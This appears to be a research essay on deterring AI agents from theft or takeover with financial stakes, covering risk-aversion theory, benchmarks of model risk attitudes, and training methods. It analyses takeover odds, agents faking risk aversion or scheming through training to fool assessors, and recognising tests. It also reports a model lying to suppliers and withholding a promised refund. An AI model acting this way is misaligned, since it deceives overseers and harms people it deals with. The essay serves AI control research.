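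Many risk-averse agents would turn down a favourable gamble once but accept a long series of such gambles, because the wins and losses tend to even out. A CARA agent that would refuse each of several independent gambles would also refuse the whole series. It turns down a gamble X when the average of e^(−αX) is above 1. For two independent gambles, the average of e^(−α(X + Y)) is the product of their separate averages, so if each is above 1, the product is too. The same reasoning covers longer series, and many copies of an agent that each face one gamble.

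The reply convincingly defends CARA's consistency, but it doesn't show that an agent will keep valuing money this way if it learns that money can buy something new. Actual AI systems would also follow CARA only roughly. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they think a general preference for likely, modest payments over unlikely, vast ones would give enough protection.

They concede that their approach fails with an agent that is nearly certain of success, because no one can make payment much more likely than that. They answer that weaker agents will come first, perhaps as earlier versions of the same system, and will have reasons to doubt that they would succeed. A tempting opportunity might be a test, or humans might be watching. Developers could pay such agents to reveal their real goals and help make their successors safe.

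In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley added that a salary worth $800 in total gives the α = 0.01 agent a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97 per cent. This assumes the agent is sure it will be paid. If it thinks it has a 51 per cent chance of being paid, as in the main example, the threshold falls to just under 51 per cent.

If risk-averse agents wait until they are nearly certain to win, the public may get no warning. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this worry, and the reply was that an agent paid to reveal its bad goals would provide a warning without the damage. In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter suggested that we might want agents to be risk-seeking, so that they attempt takeovers early and fail. He thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from a deal.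 That seems right, but his proposal means giving agents a real chance of success. Thornley thinks this chance would have to be above 1 per cent for them to try at all. The commenter eventually leaned towards risk aversion if developers could choose.

If a small payment can satisfy an agent, somebody else might also find it easy to bribe. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a risk-averse agent cares about how credible an offer is, not how big it is. If it thinks its developer is 51 per cent likely to pay a promised $394 and an outsider is 50 per cent likely to keep a promise, it stays loyal even if the outsider promises the universe. But that advantage disappears if the outsider pays in advance. About $70 that the agent was certain to keep would match a 51 per cent chance of $394.

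Risk aversion could even make a takeover look like the safe option, if the agent fears a disaster that it could prevent by taking control. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that wants blue paperclips, hates red ones, and faces a 20 per cent chance that 2,000 red ones will appear. Rebelling would halve that chance. The AI still cooperates, because a payment that buys 394 blue paperclips offsets 98 per cent of the harm by the AI's own values, and it expects to have the payment in 51 per cent of the bad cases. Cooperation therefore leaves a 9.8 per cent chance of a disaster without the payment, compared with 10 per cent for rebellion. A disaster is still slightly bad even with the payment, so the AI only just prefers to cooperate. The margin would be wider if the AI were surer of payment, but would vanish if the payment were useless in a disaster.

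### What the agent wants and what money buys

An agent can value its goal linearly and still be risk-averse about money. The theorem prover might value its thousandth theorem as much as its first, but if it proves the easiest theorems first, each new one costs more. If proving twice as many theorems takes four times the money, the agent's utility over money is proportional to the square root of its wealth, and a $500,000 stake deters it while p is below about one in 34,000. To deter a one-in-a-million attempt, the client would need a stake of about $14,200, instead of $100 million if theorems had a fixed price.

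An AI that values its goal linearly will also value money linearly if each extra unit of money advances the goal by the same amount. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that values paperclips linearly, can always turn one more unit of resources into one more paperclip, knows this, and chooses whatever it believes serves its goal best. Such an AI must be risk-neutral in resources. Training could make it risk-averse only by changing its values, beliefs or basic rationality. They expect its values to change, since false beliefs or irrational choices would hurt its performance in the rest of training. This is also why they would train and pay AIs with real resources instead of points, which an AI could care about in addition to paperclips.

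The theorem prover is risk-averse without any such change of values, because each additional theorem takes more resources to prove. But its caution therefore depends on facts about mathematics and computing, which may be different for an agent that has taken over.

#### When returns stop diminishing

An agent with $1 million has to work with the chips, laboratories and experts that already exist, and it soon uses up the best opportunities. An agent that controlled the economy could create more of all three. If its goal is to make paperclips, doubling its factories and steel will roughly double its output, so returns at the largest scales may be close to linear. If its goal is to prove theorems, returns could keep diminishing for much longer, because proving the same theorem twice adds nothing and the next one may be harder.

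A stake can become much less effective if the agent's utility is linear in resources, even if the linear part begins far above its present wealth. Suppose the theorem prover's utility follows the square root of its resources up to $1 billion, and after that each extra dollar is worth as much as the billionth. The $500,000 stake now deters it only while p is below one in 5.4 million, instead of one in 34,000. The agent would still make the same choices in every gamble with outcomes below $1 billion, so nobody could detect the change by testing it with those gambles.

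Training has the same difficulty, because developers can only afford to train on small gambles. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained models towards CARA. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studied whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones.

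Returns to resources can also increase. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* imagined an all-out war whose winner decides everything. Resources would be almost worthless to the agent until it had nearly enough to win, and then each extra unit would be worth more than the one before. Thornley agreed that the agent's attitude to resources would then depend entirely on how they affected its chance of winning. He thought the situation unlikely, because even a small chance that resources could help in some other way would make the agent cautious again.

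A threshold can also exist without a war. If the theorem prover wants only the $2.5 million training run for a better prover, and can't otherwise raise more than its $1 million, it would accept any gamble that might bring in the rest, however poor the odds, and the $500,000 stake would not deter it.

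## Measuring and training an agent's attitude to resources

The stake needed to deter a takeover attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of success is about $1 for one kind of agent and $100 million for another, so a client would want to know which kind it is dealing with. Economists measure people's attitudes to risk by offering them gambles. Researchers now do the same with language models, and some have tried to train models to be more cautious.

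### The certainty equivalent

Suppose someone offers the theorem prover a choice between a fixed number of tokens (an invented currency) and a coin flip that pays 20 tokens or nothing. It would presumably prefer the flip to 5 tokens, and 15 tokens to the flip. Its certainty equivalent is the amount in between that it finds exactly as good as the flip. The flip pays 10 tokens on average, so a risk-neutral agent's certainty equivalent is 10. A risk-averse agent's is lower and a risk-seeking agent's is higher. For a CARA agent with α = 0.05 per token, the flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 0.316, which gives a certainty equivalent of 7.6 tokens.

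Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used this method on language models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They had each model choose between the flip and a sure number of tokens, 50 times for each whole number from 5 to 15, and estimated the sure amount the model would choose half the time. A model that maximises expected value and takes the sure option when the two tie at 10 tokens will switch to it between 9 and 10, so a result of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

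OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards that figure. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. An assessor who tested an agent built on GPT-4.1 would have to retest it after an upgrade.

We can't infer much about whether a stake would deter a takeover from a single certainty equivalent, because very different utility functions can produce the same one. We would expect GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens from a CARA agent with α of about 0.05, but also from an agent with logarithmic utility that already owns about 12 tokens. If each agent stakes 20 tokens and could win a trillion by a takeover, the stake deters the CARA agent when the takeover's chance of success is below 64 per cent, but deters the logarithmic agent only when that chance is below 4 per cent.

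### Larger sums and other currencies

Testing gambles of several sizes helps tell such agents apart. Mikaelson and colleagues offered coin flips that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The last two columns below show the share of the average that a model would give up to avoid the flip.

| Model | Certainty equivalent of the 20-token flip | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
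|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | about 0% | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | within 4% of neutral | within 4% of neutral |

Claude Sonnet 5 looks risk-neutral with tokens, yet it would accept a sure $7.6 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, giving up 24 per cent of the expected value. None of the models behaves like an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). A CARA agent that gave up 5 per cent on a version of this gamble with an expected value of $10 would give up about 48 per cent at $1,000. At $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are closer to an agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth, which would give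 up 13 per cent.

It isn't clear why the newer models become more cautious. They may be copying people, who also become more risk-averse in experiments when more money is at stake. Training could be another cause. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest systematically increased their risk aversion.

In another condition, the tokens stood for computing power, which is closer than dollars to what the theorem prover needs. The prompt explained that a higher final number of tokens would mean more GPU cores for whoever received them, but gave no exchange rate. When the cores would go to the model itself, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) became more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't change its answers, whatever the tokens stood for and whoever received them. Of the 42 comparisons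 between tokens with and without consequences that passed the quality checks, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution.

#### Claude Opus 5 and the stability table

Claude Opus 5 was the clearest exception to the trend towards risk neutrality. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the realistic scenarios that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, while most other models stayed close to neutral in almost all of them.

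The paper is inconsistent about how stable Claude Opus 5's answers are. The text describes the model as "substantially more stable than the other models", but the accompanying table shows that its answers were the least stable of the four. Over repeated runs, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for the other three models. Showing the sure amounts together rather than one at a time also changed Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by as much as 1.46 tokens, but didn't change the other models'. The table agrees with the rest of the paper, so the sentence in the text is probably a mistake.

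When Claude Opus 5 chooses for itself, its figure is only 0.4 tokens below the risk-neutral one. The question's layout matters to an assessor because changing it can move Claude's figure by more than three times that amount.

Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, is even harder to assess, and refused every question about tokens for itself. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first.

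### Training risk aversion on small gambles

Developers can afford to train risk aversion only on small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it carries over to enormous ones. They trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, aiming for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01 per dollar. They then tested the models with prizes of up to $10 million, and finally with prizes far larger than the world economy. In each of these last questions, the model could choose "Cooperate", for a likelier but smaller prize, or "Rebel", for a less likely but vastly larger one.

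Several methods have been used on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers that reach the risk-averse choice. Tie training is the same, except that some questions have two or three options that are exactly equally good. In direct preference optimisation, the model is trained on pairs of answers to favour the risk-averse one over the one that maximises expected value. Activation steering instead changes the model's internal signals while it runs.

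| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |
| Tie training | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The abstract on the ICML website gives somewhat different figures: 65 per cent for supervised fine-tuning, 67 per cent for tie training and 46 per cent for preference optimisation. It also reports that steering worked poorly on Qwen, so the 39 per cent is the least reliable figure in the table.

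Going from 2 to 70 per cent is a large improvement, considering that the largest prizes in training were $100. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their LessWrong post about the paper that even the best models chose to rebel about a third of the time, and they don't consider this reliable enough for a failsafe. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of choosing to rebel at each of ten independent opportunities would have a 97 per cent chance of choosing to rebel at least once.

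A model can also pass this test without having anything like a CARA utility function. With α = 0.01, a prize of $1,000 gives 99.995 per cent of the highest possible utility, so at large stakes a CARA agent takes whichever prize is more likely. A model that had learned only this rule would do equally well. The benchmark has separate questions on which the rule can fail, because the more likely prize may be as little as $10.50.

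### Training a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach risk aversion as a character trait. They wrote twelve short "constitutions", lists of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The constitutions also specified CARA with α = 0.01. The researchers used these constitutions to train four open models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, two from Qwen and two from Gemma.

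The training method was on-policy distillation. The model being trained (the student) answered each question without the constitution in its prompt. A frozen copy of the same model (the teacher) had the constitution in its prompt and calculated how likely it was to write each word of the student's answer. Training adjusted the student so that its word choices moved closer to the teacher's. The questions were 960 open-ended situations, on subjects from personal finance to allocating computing power for research. Dhoot and colleagues left out questions that had two options and numerical probabilities, so no student practised the format of the later test.

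All four models became risk-averse with the constitution in their prompts, but the training worked much better on Gemma than on Qwen. The Gemma students almost matched their teachers. Their caution about money carried over strongly to gambles over GPU-hours, and more weakly to gambles over lives saved or a user's money. Zhang and colleagues' methods transferred about as well to these other goods.

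#### Changing the format of the question

The results were different when the researchers hid the decision inside a longer task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked it to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained student made the risk-averse choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained with the methods of Zhang and colleagues. On Gemma, those methods did as well or better.

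The Qwen result is encouraging, but it compares the best of twelve students with the alternatives, and each test had only 64 to 70 questions, so luck may account for part of the gap. The failures may be more informative. Models trained on menus often answered as if they still had a menu when asked to divide a budget, and put everything on the gamble. Part of what they learned seems to be how to answer a certain kind of question. The larger Gemma student was instead too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion, and an agent that is too risk-averse may prefer a small, safe theft to an honest payment.

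Character training also had the side effect of making all four models favour immediate rewards more in a set of questionnaires, though their stated interest in wealth hardly changed. If this preference carried over to their behaviour, it would make a stake a weaker deterrent, because an honest agent has to wait for its money while a thief can spend the proceeds at once.

### What answers about gambles can show

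Hypothetical gambles measure an agent's utility function only if its answers reflect what it wants. In a typical question, Zhang and colleagues ask the model to imagine it has become an artificial agent with its own bank account. The model may answer as it thinks such a character would, as a person would, or as a responsible assistant should. Claude Opus 5 valued the 20-token flip at 9.10 tokens for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI, so one model can express three different attitudes to the same gamble.

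A model may choose a cautious option for reasons unrelated to how it values resources. In Mikaelson and colleagues' autonomy scenario, the model chooses between making 14% of decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of making 80% or 10% that way. Claude Opus 5 took the 14%, explaining that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes. If that is its real reason, its choice doesn't show how quickly extra resources lose value to it. An agent that planned to escape would also have good reason to give this answer.

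Risk-neutral answers are just as hard to interpret. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are consistent because they treat each question as arithmetic, which a model could do without wanting the tokens. GPT-4o ignored the surrounding story in 35 per cent of the cases where it chose the option with the higher expected value, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-5.6. The researchers argue that maximising the expected amount of a good is strong evidence of risk neutrality, unless the good becomes more valuable the more one has. But this holds only if the model wants the good, and they note that money may not serve any of a model's ends.

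There is some evidence that models' attitudes to risk extend beyond simple gambles. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a drone, assess patients and invest money, and measured how cautiously each acted at a given level of perceived danger. Five of the models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. A client could use the ranking to choose between the five models, but not to predict what any of them would do to keep $40,000.

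No one has tested a model by giving it a real chance of taking control, and no one could do so safely. In the test with astronomical prizes, the model only writes down which option it would choose. Zhang and colleagues also worry that future systems will recognise fake gambles, in which case training on those gambles might not affect how the systems treat real resources.

### Inferences about one agent

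An assessor should test the theorem prover with the goal and instructions it will have at work, because the bare model may answer differently. Mikaelson and colleagues found that, in some scenarios, most of the variation in answers came from adding a one-sentence instruction to maximise some quantity. The assessor should also offer small gambles over GPU-hours and carry out the outcomes. If the agent's choices stay the same when the wording and format change, they are reasonable evidence of how it will treat similar gambles of about that size.

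That may be all the client needs to know to prevent an ordinary theft. Suppose the prover has $1 million in total, could steal $10,000, and has a one-in-five chance of being caught and losing both its stake and the stolen money. To deter the theft, the stake must exceed $40,000 if the prover is risk-neutral, or about $39,000 if it has logarithmic utility. An assessor who can't tell which kind of prover it is can require the larger stake at little extra cost.

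For a takeover with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $100 trillion, the same uncertainty means the necessary stake could be as little as about $18 or as much as $100 million. The tests can't resolve this, because an agent that intends to defect can pretend to be risk-averse in order to post a smaller stake, and even an honest agent's attitude to coin flips may not extend to a prize it has never been offered. Cautious answers are therefore not a good reason to lower the stake. Risk-neutral answers don't prove that the agent would gamble on a takeover, but a client who relies on the stake to prevent one should assume that it might.

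## Telling whether the agent values money for its own sake

Training might have made the theorem prover value money terminally, so that it would rather have $40,000 than not, even if it could never spend any of it. Such an agent minds forfeiture even when money can't buy it anything.

Suppose each $1,000 buys a theorem, but this prover also values every $2,000 it holds as much as one more theorem. It still spends whatever it can, because $2,000 buys two theorems and holding the money is worth only one, so its purchases look exactly like those of a prover that sees money only as a means. The two differ once the operator freezes the account. Forfeiting $40,000 is then no loss to the ordinary prover, but to the money-loving one it is as bad as losing 20 theorems. If each could seize computing power worth 100 theorems, with a one-in-five chance of detection, no stake would deter the ordinary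 prover, but one above $800,000 would deter the money-loving one.

Unfortunately, an agent that likes money for its own sake also always has a reason to take more. An ordinary prover with a frozen account has no use for a client's $10,000 and so isn't tempted to steal it, but an agent that likes money would still want it. This liking doesn't change the size of the stake needed to deter a risk-neutral agent from stealing money, because it raises the value of the stake and of the stolen money in proportion.

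### How training could produce the liking

A developer might train a trading agent by scoring each attempt on the profit it made and adjusting the model towards whatever the high-scoring attempts did. The agent might come to want profit, a high balance, or satisfied clients, because all three goals would produce the same behaviour in training as long as profit satisfies the clients. Nobody could tell which goal the agent had until it faced a situation where they would lead to different behaviour.

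Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied goal misgeneralisation in video games. This is when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. In one game, the agent had to open chests, and each chest used up a key. There were more chests than keys in training, so it always made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers made keys more plentiful than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. They were treating a means as something like an end, and an agent that has learned to collect money might do the same.

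More varied training helped. Ordinary training can miss the problem because developers usually train for the best average score. If surplus keys turn up in one level in 10,000, an agent that wastes time on them loses almost nothing on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can come close to the best average score and still have the wrong goal, but that this can't happen if training comes close to minimising the agent's worst expected regret, the gap between its score and the best score available. Existing methods based on regret were more robust in simple grid worlds, though they didn't always find the policy the theory recommends. A developer who wants an agent to treat money as a means should therefore include plenty of tasks in which extra money is useless.

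Thornley and MacAskill expect training to reinforce resource-seeking, because AIs will need to acquire resources to complete many of their tasks. But frequently rewarding a behavior may not be enough to make a model like it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, like alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, even though developers often reward models for tedious work. This is only weak evidence about money, since training may reward finishing a tedious task without rewarding doing more of it.

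A language model could also learn to like money from text, in which people celebrate windfalls before deciding what to buy. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) collected ten models' reported feelings about monetary outcomes. The reports were systematic but didn't fully match the models' choices. The paper suggests that the reported feelings may come from tuning towards agreeable answers, or from human language, which is more positive than human experience. It found no robust evidence that they help explain choices after controlling for the sums of money. A model that says losing $40,000 would hurt may therefore just be repeating a pattern in human writing.

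### People and chimpanzees

Psychologists also find it hard to tell whether people value money for its own sake. Lea and Webley, in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), distinguish wanting money for what it buys from wanting it the way people want a drug, which mimics a natural incentive without providing its biological benefit. They think money's usefulness can't fully explain why people want it. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a reply to their article, objects that the distinction is too loose to be much use for understanding money.

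In the 1930s, the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put tokens into a machine that gave them grapes. The chimpanzees worked for tokens, but learned to prefer the ones that bought grapes to brass ones that bought nothing. We would expect this if they valued the tokens as a means of getting grapes.

The comparison with AI agents fails because a language model has no hunger or other evolved drive that money could imitate, and has only read about people who have such drives. An animal also tends to stop working for tokens once they no longer buy food. By contrast, developers usually don't change a model's weights after training, so a liking for money learned in training could last even if the agent never managed to buy anything.

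### What experiments on models have found

Written tests of wealth-seeking go back at least to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues, 2022), which found that larger models expressed more desire to acquire resources. Any agent with a use for money might give the same answers, so these tests can't distinguish valuing money for its own sake from valuing it as a means to something else.

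Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, came closer to a method. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The larger the model, the better such a function described it. They then tested whether models value some states as means, using 20 small scenarios with two starting states and two final ones. One starting state might have a 70 per cent chance of ending well and the other a 20 per cent chance. If a model values the starting states only as means, then

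value of a starting state = sum of (chance of each final state × value of that final state).

Larger models fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic chances with unrealistic ones. The same equation could in principle show whether a model values money for its own sake. If a model valued $40,000 more than everything the money could lead to, the difference would be the value it placed on the money itself. Mazeika and colleagues did not do this calculation. Their main questions about money compared $1,000 now with larger sums later. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's do, but an agent could prefer money sooner whether it wanted to spend it or just to have it.

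The fitted utilities may not motivate a model at all. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work written for the high-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons, so the models could have done better.

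None of the outcomes was money for the model, and writing a slightly better essay is different from deciding whether to steal. Still, the experiment suggests that if a client asks an agent how much it would mind losing its stake, even a sincere and consistent answer might be unrelated to what the agent does.

*Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' preferences affected their behaviour. The researchers told models to send money to various recipients, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how often the models retried. Every model retried more for some recipients than for others, and tended to retry more when it said it liked the donation more. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro retried most when they could choose the recipient themselves. These models seem to respond to where money goes, which is consistent with valuing money as a means but doesn't rule out valuing it for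 its own sake as well.

Agents that run businesses provide some further hints. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop for profit in an experiment called Project Vend. The model sold goods at a loss, handed out discounts, and turned down an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. An agent that valued money for its own sake would presumably have accepted, unless it was bad at business. Andon Labs later told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its balance in a simulated vending business, and the model lied to suppliers and withheld a refund it had promised. But an agent whose instructions make money the goal behaves as if it valued money for its own sake, and may stop as soon as the instructions change.

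### Training on money and training on points

Thornley and MacAskill's plan to make AIs risk-averse depends on what kind of reward shapes an AI's terminal values. They considered a very cheap option, which was to train AIs to be cautious about "points", a score that the developer controls. An AI might well come to care about points. But if it also valued paperclips linearly, it could make every choice about points correctly and still gamble on a takeover. Points don't buy paperclips, so the training wouldn't change how the AI values paperclips.

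If the AI can spend its winnings on paperclips, every gamble over money is also a gamble over paperclips. Thornley and MacAskill therefore conjecture that training an AI to be cautious with real money would also change how it values paperclips.

The values could change in an unhelpful way, however. The AI might keep its old interest in paperclips and add a separate, easily satisfied liking for money. Suppose its utility becomes

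u(w) = (1 − e^(−0.01w)) + cw,

where the part in brackets is the new liking for money and cw is the old interest in what money buys. Let c be one billionth. On prizes of up to $100, the second part adds at most a ten-millionth to the AI's utility, so trainers would see a perfectly cautious agent. On a prize of $100 trillion it adds 100,000, while the first part can never exceed 1. Even if the AI were certain to receive $1 million for cooperating, it would attempt a takeover with any chance of success above about one in 100,000. In effect, money has become another kind of points.

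Training with real money still limits c in a way that training on points doesn't. If c were as large as 0.01, the AI would value an even chance of winning $100 at about $45 instead of $38, and trainers could notice and correct this. That is some reason to prefer real resources, but small gambles can't rule out an interest that matters only when the prize is enormous.

An AI could also pass the training without changing its values, by choosing cautiously so that its developers don't modify it. Thornley and MacAskill concede that their training wouldn't stop an AI that was already scheming in this way and wanted vast resources. They hope an AI would learn risk aversion before it understood its situation well enough to scheme. In support, they cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from a single pass through 32 examples.

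Nobody appears to have directly compared training a model on points with training it on money it can spend. Zhang and colleagues and Dhoot and colleagues trained models without paying them, yet the models' caution carried over from dollars to GPU-hours. Caution may therefore spread between resources without real payment, at least in what models write. This doesn't show whether the caution reaches their terminal values, and Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for anyone to use them to buy the models' cooperation. Researchers could test Thornley and MacAskill's conjecture by training one copy of a model on points and another on money it could really spend, then offering both copies gambles over something new, such as laboratory time. If only the second copy were cautious, that would support the conjecture.

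### The unspendable-money test

An assessor can separate the two kinds of value by keeping a sum the same and changing whether the agent can spend it. Suppose three copies of the theorem prover each have a balance of 40,000. The first copy has dollars that it can spend. The second has real dollars in a permanently locked account, so no one can use them. The third has tokens that stand for nothing.

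Each copy learns that it will lose its balance unless it protects the balance with computing time it could otherwise use to prove theorems. The assessor increases the computing time required until the copy gives up the balance.

| Hypothesis | Spendable dollars | Locked dollars | Meaningless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent values money only as a means | Protects them | Lets them go | Lets them go |
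| It also values money for its own sake | Protects them | Protects them, perhaps less | Lets them go |
| It wants any number in its account to be high | Protects them | Protects them | Protects them as much as locked dollars |
| Money doesn't motivate it | Lets them go | Lets them go | Lets them go |

Suppose the copies give up 40, 10 and 2 theorems. The 2 presumably reflects tidiness or obedience, so the assessor subtracts it from the 10. That leaves 8 theorems as the value the agent places on the locked dollars for their own sake, or one theorem for every $5,000.

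The test works only if the agent has to give up something other than money. Mikaelson and colleagues came close to this design by varying whether tokens stood for dollars, GPU cores or a change to a model's internal signals that would make it more helpful. But every prize in their gambles was in tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers stayed the same whatever the tokens stood for, but a risk-neutral agent would also make the same choices if it cared a tenth as much about tokens, so the answers don't show how much the model wants what the tokens stand for.

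Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built an environment that an assessor could adapt. Claude models explored four rooms, each containing letters on a different theme: the model's own stated interests, coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. The researchers then tested whether adding costs and rewards changed where the models went. An assessor could put dollars in the criticism room, spendable in some runs and locked in others, and record how long the agent stayed there.

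The assessor could also test whether the agent takes money it can't use, by leaving somebody else's locked balance where the agent can transfer it to its own name. Only an agent that values money for its own sake has a reason to make the transfer. If the agent protects its own locked balance but leaves the other person's alone, it may be copying people's dislike of losses, or it may just respect other people's property.

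#### Confounds

The agent may not believe the account will stay locked. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will unlock the account, then $40,000 is worth 8 theorems to it purely as a means, the same figure attributed to terminal value in the example above. The assessor could reduce this doubt by locking the funds in a blockchain program that has no way to release them and letting the agent read the code. Asking the agent for its estimate would also help, if it answers honestly.

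Wording can also distort the result. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money would make up for inconveniences such as waiting, and found that some models suddenly tended to refuse at €10, €100 and €1,000. An assessor should therefore repeat the test with sums that aren't round, such as $38,750, and shouldn't infer much from a change at a single amount.

*Artificial Effort* (2026) combined the presence or absence of a promised payment with either a standard or a human persona. The assessor could use the same design to check for imitation. If the theorem prover protects locked dollars only when its prompt describes it as a person, it is probably playing a character who likes money. The prompt also shouldn't tell it to make a profit, unless it will have that instruction in its actual work.

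The hardest confound to remove is that the agent may recognise the test. If it hopes to post only a small stake, it has a reason to work hard to protect money it can't spend, so that the client believes any forfeiture would hurt it. It has a reason to ignore that money if it hopes to be trusted with other people's. A client who can't tell whether the agent values money for its own sake should assume that the agent cares about a stake only for what it could do with the money, but should still guard against the agent taking money it has no way to spend.

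## Estimating how quickly the agent could earn the money back

A client might doubt that any stake could matter to a very productive agent, because the loss may look temporary. If the theorem prover earned $10,000 a day selling proof-checking services, it could replace a forfeited stake of $1 million in 100 days.

A prover that forfeits a $1 million stake and then earns $10,000 a day would have earned the same income if it had kept the stake. After 100 days it has $1 million, while a prover that kept its stake has $2 million. The gap is still $1 million after ten years, or larger if both invest their savings. A risk-neutral agent that already earns as much as it can therefore loses the whole stake permanently, whether it earns $10,000 a day or $10.

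Replacement time is the stake divided by the agent's daily income after costs. Replacement cost is the value of what the agent gives up by having to earn the money again. The prover could replace its $1 million stake in only 100 days, but it would still lose all the theorems that the money would have bought.

A fast earner also has less use for stolen money, so the stake needed to deter it from ordinary theft hardly depends on how much it earns. High earnings make a stake less likely to deter the agent mainly when defection would bring it something far beyond its income, such as control of the economy.

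### When speed lowers the loss

An agent with an open-ended goal should have no spare earning capacity to use after a forfeiture, unless it has something better to do or somebody is stopping it from earning more. A prover that spends half of each day on its own theorems can switch to paid work, but then it proves fewer theorems. If it has divided its time sensibly, its last hour of theorem proving is worth about as much to it as an hour's pay, so to earn another $1 million it must give up theorems worth roughly $1 million to it.

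The prover gives up little by earning back a forfeited stake if a rule would otherwise have kept it idle. Suppose an operator lets the prover take paid work only while its balance, including any stake, is below $1 million. If the prover posts $1 million for a year, it can't earn anything while the stake is held. If it forfeits the stake on the first day, it can go back to work and earn another $1 million in 100 days, long before the client would have returned the original. It loses only the running costs of those 100 days and whatever else it would have done with the time.

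Speed can also lower the loss because extra money matters less to a richer agent. At $10,000 a day, the prover earns $3.65 million a year. If it expects this to continue indefinitely and discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, its earnings are worth $3.65 million/0.1, or $36.5 million, today. With no other savings, it falls from $37.5 million to $36.5 million when it forfeits $1 million. Under logarithmic utility it loses

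ln(37.5/36.5) ≈ 0.027.

An agent with no income and $2 million in total loses ln(2/1), or about 0.69, when it forfeits the same stake. This loss is about 26 times as large. The table shows how this changes the highest chance of success at which a $1 million stake deters a takeover.

| Utility over resources | No income, $1 million besides the stake | $10,000 a day, no savings besides the stake |
|---|---|---|
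| Linear | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Logarithmic | 3.8% | 0.18% |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | 63% | 63% |

The prize is $100 trillion, or unlimited under CARA, and the agent is sure to get its stake back if it cooperates. We also assume that it keeps earning after a failed attempt, although it could lose customers because of a bad record.

Earning power weakens the stake only in the logarithmic row. For a CARA agent, future earnings cancel out of the condition just as other wealth does. The logarithmic figure depends on the income lasting. If the operator will replace the prover after a year, its remaining earnings are worth about $3.5 million, and forfeiture lowers its utility by 0.25 instead of 0.027. The prover also can't spend most of that $36.5 million for years unless somebody will lend to an AI agent against its future income.

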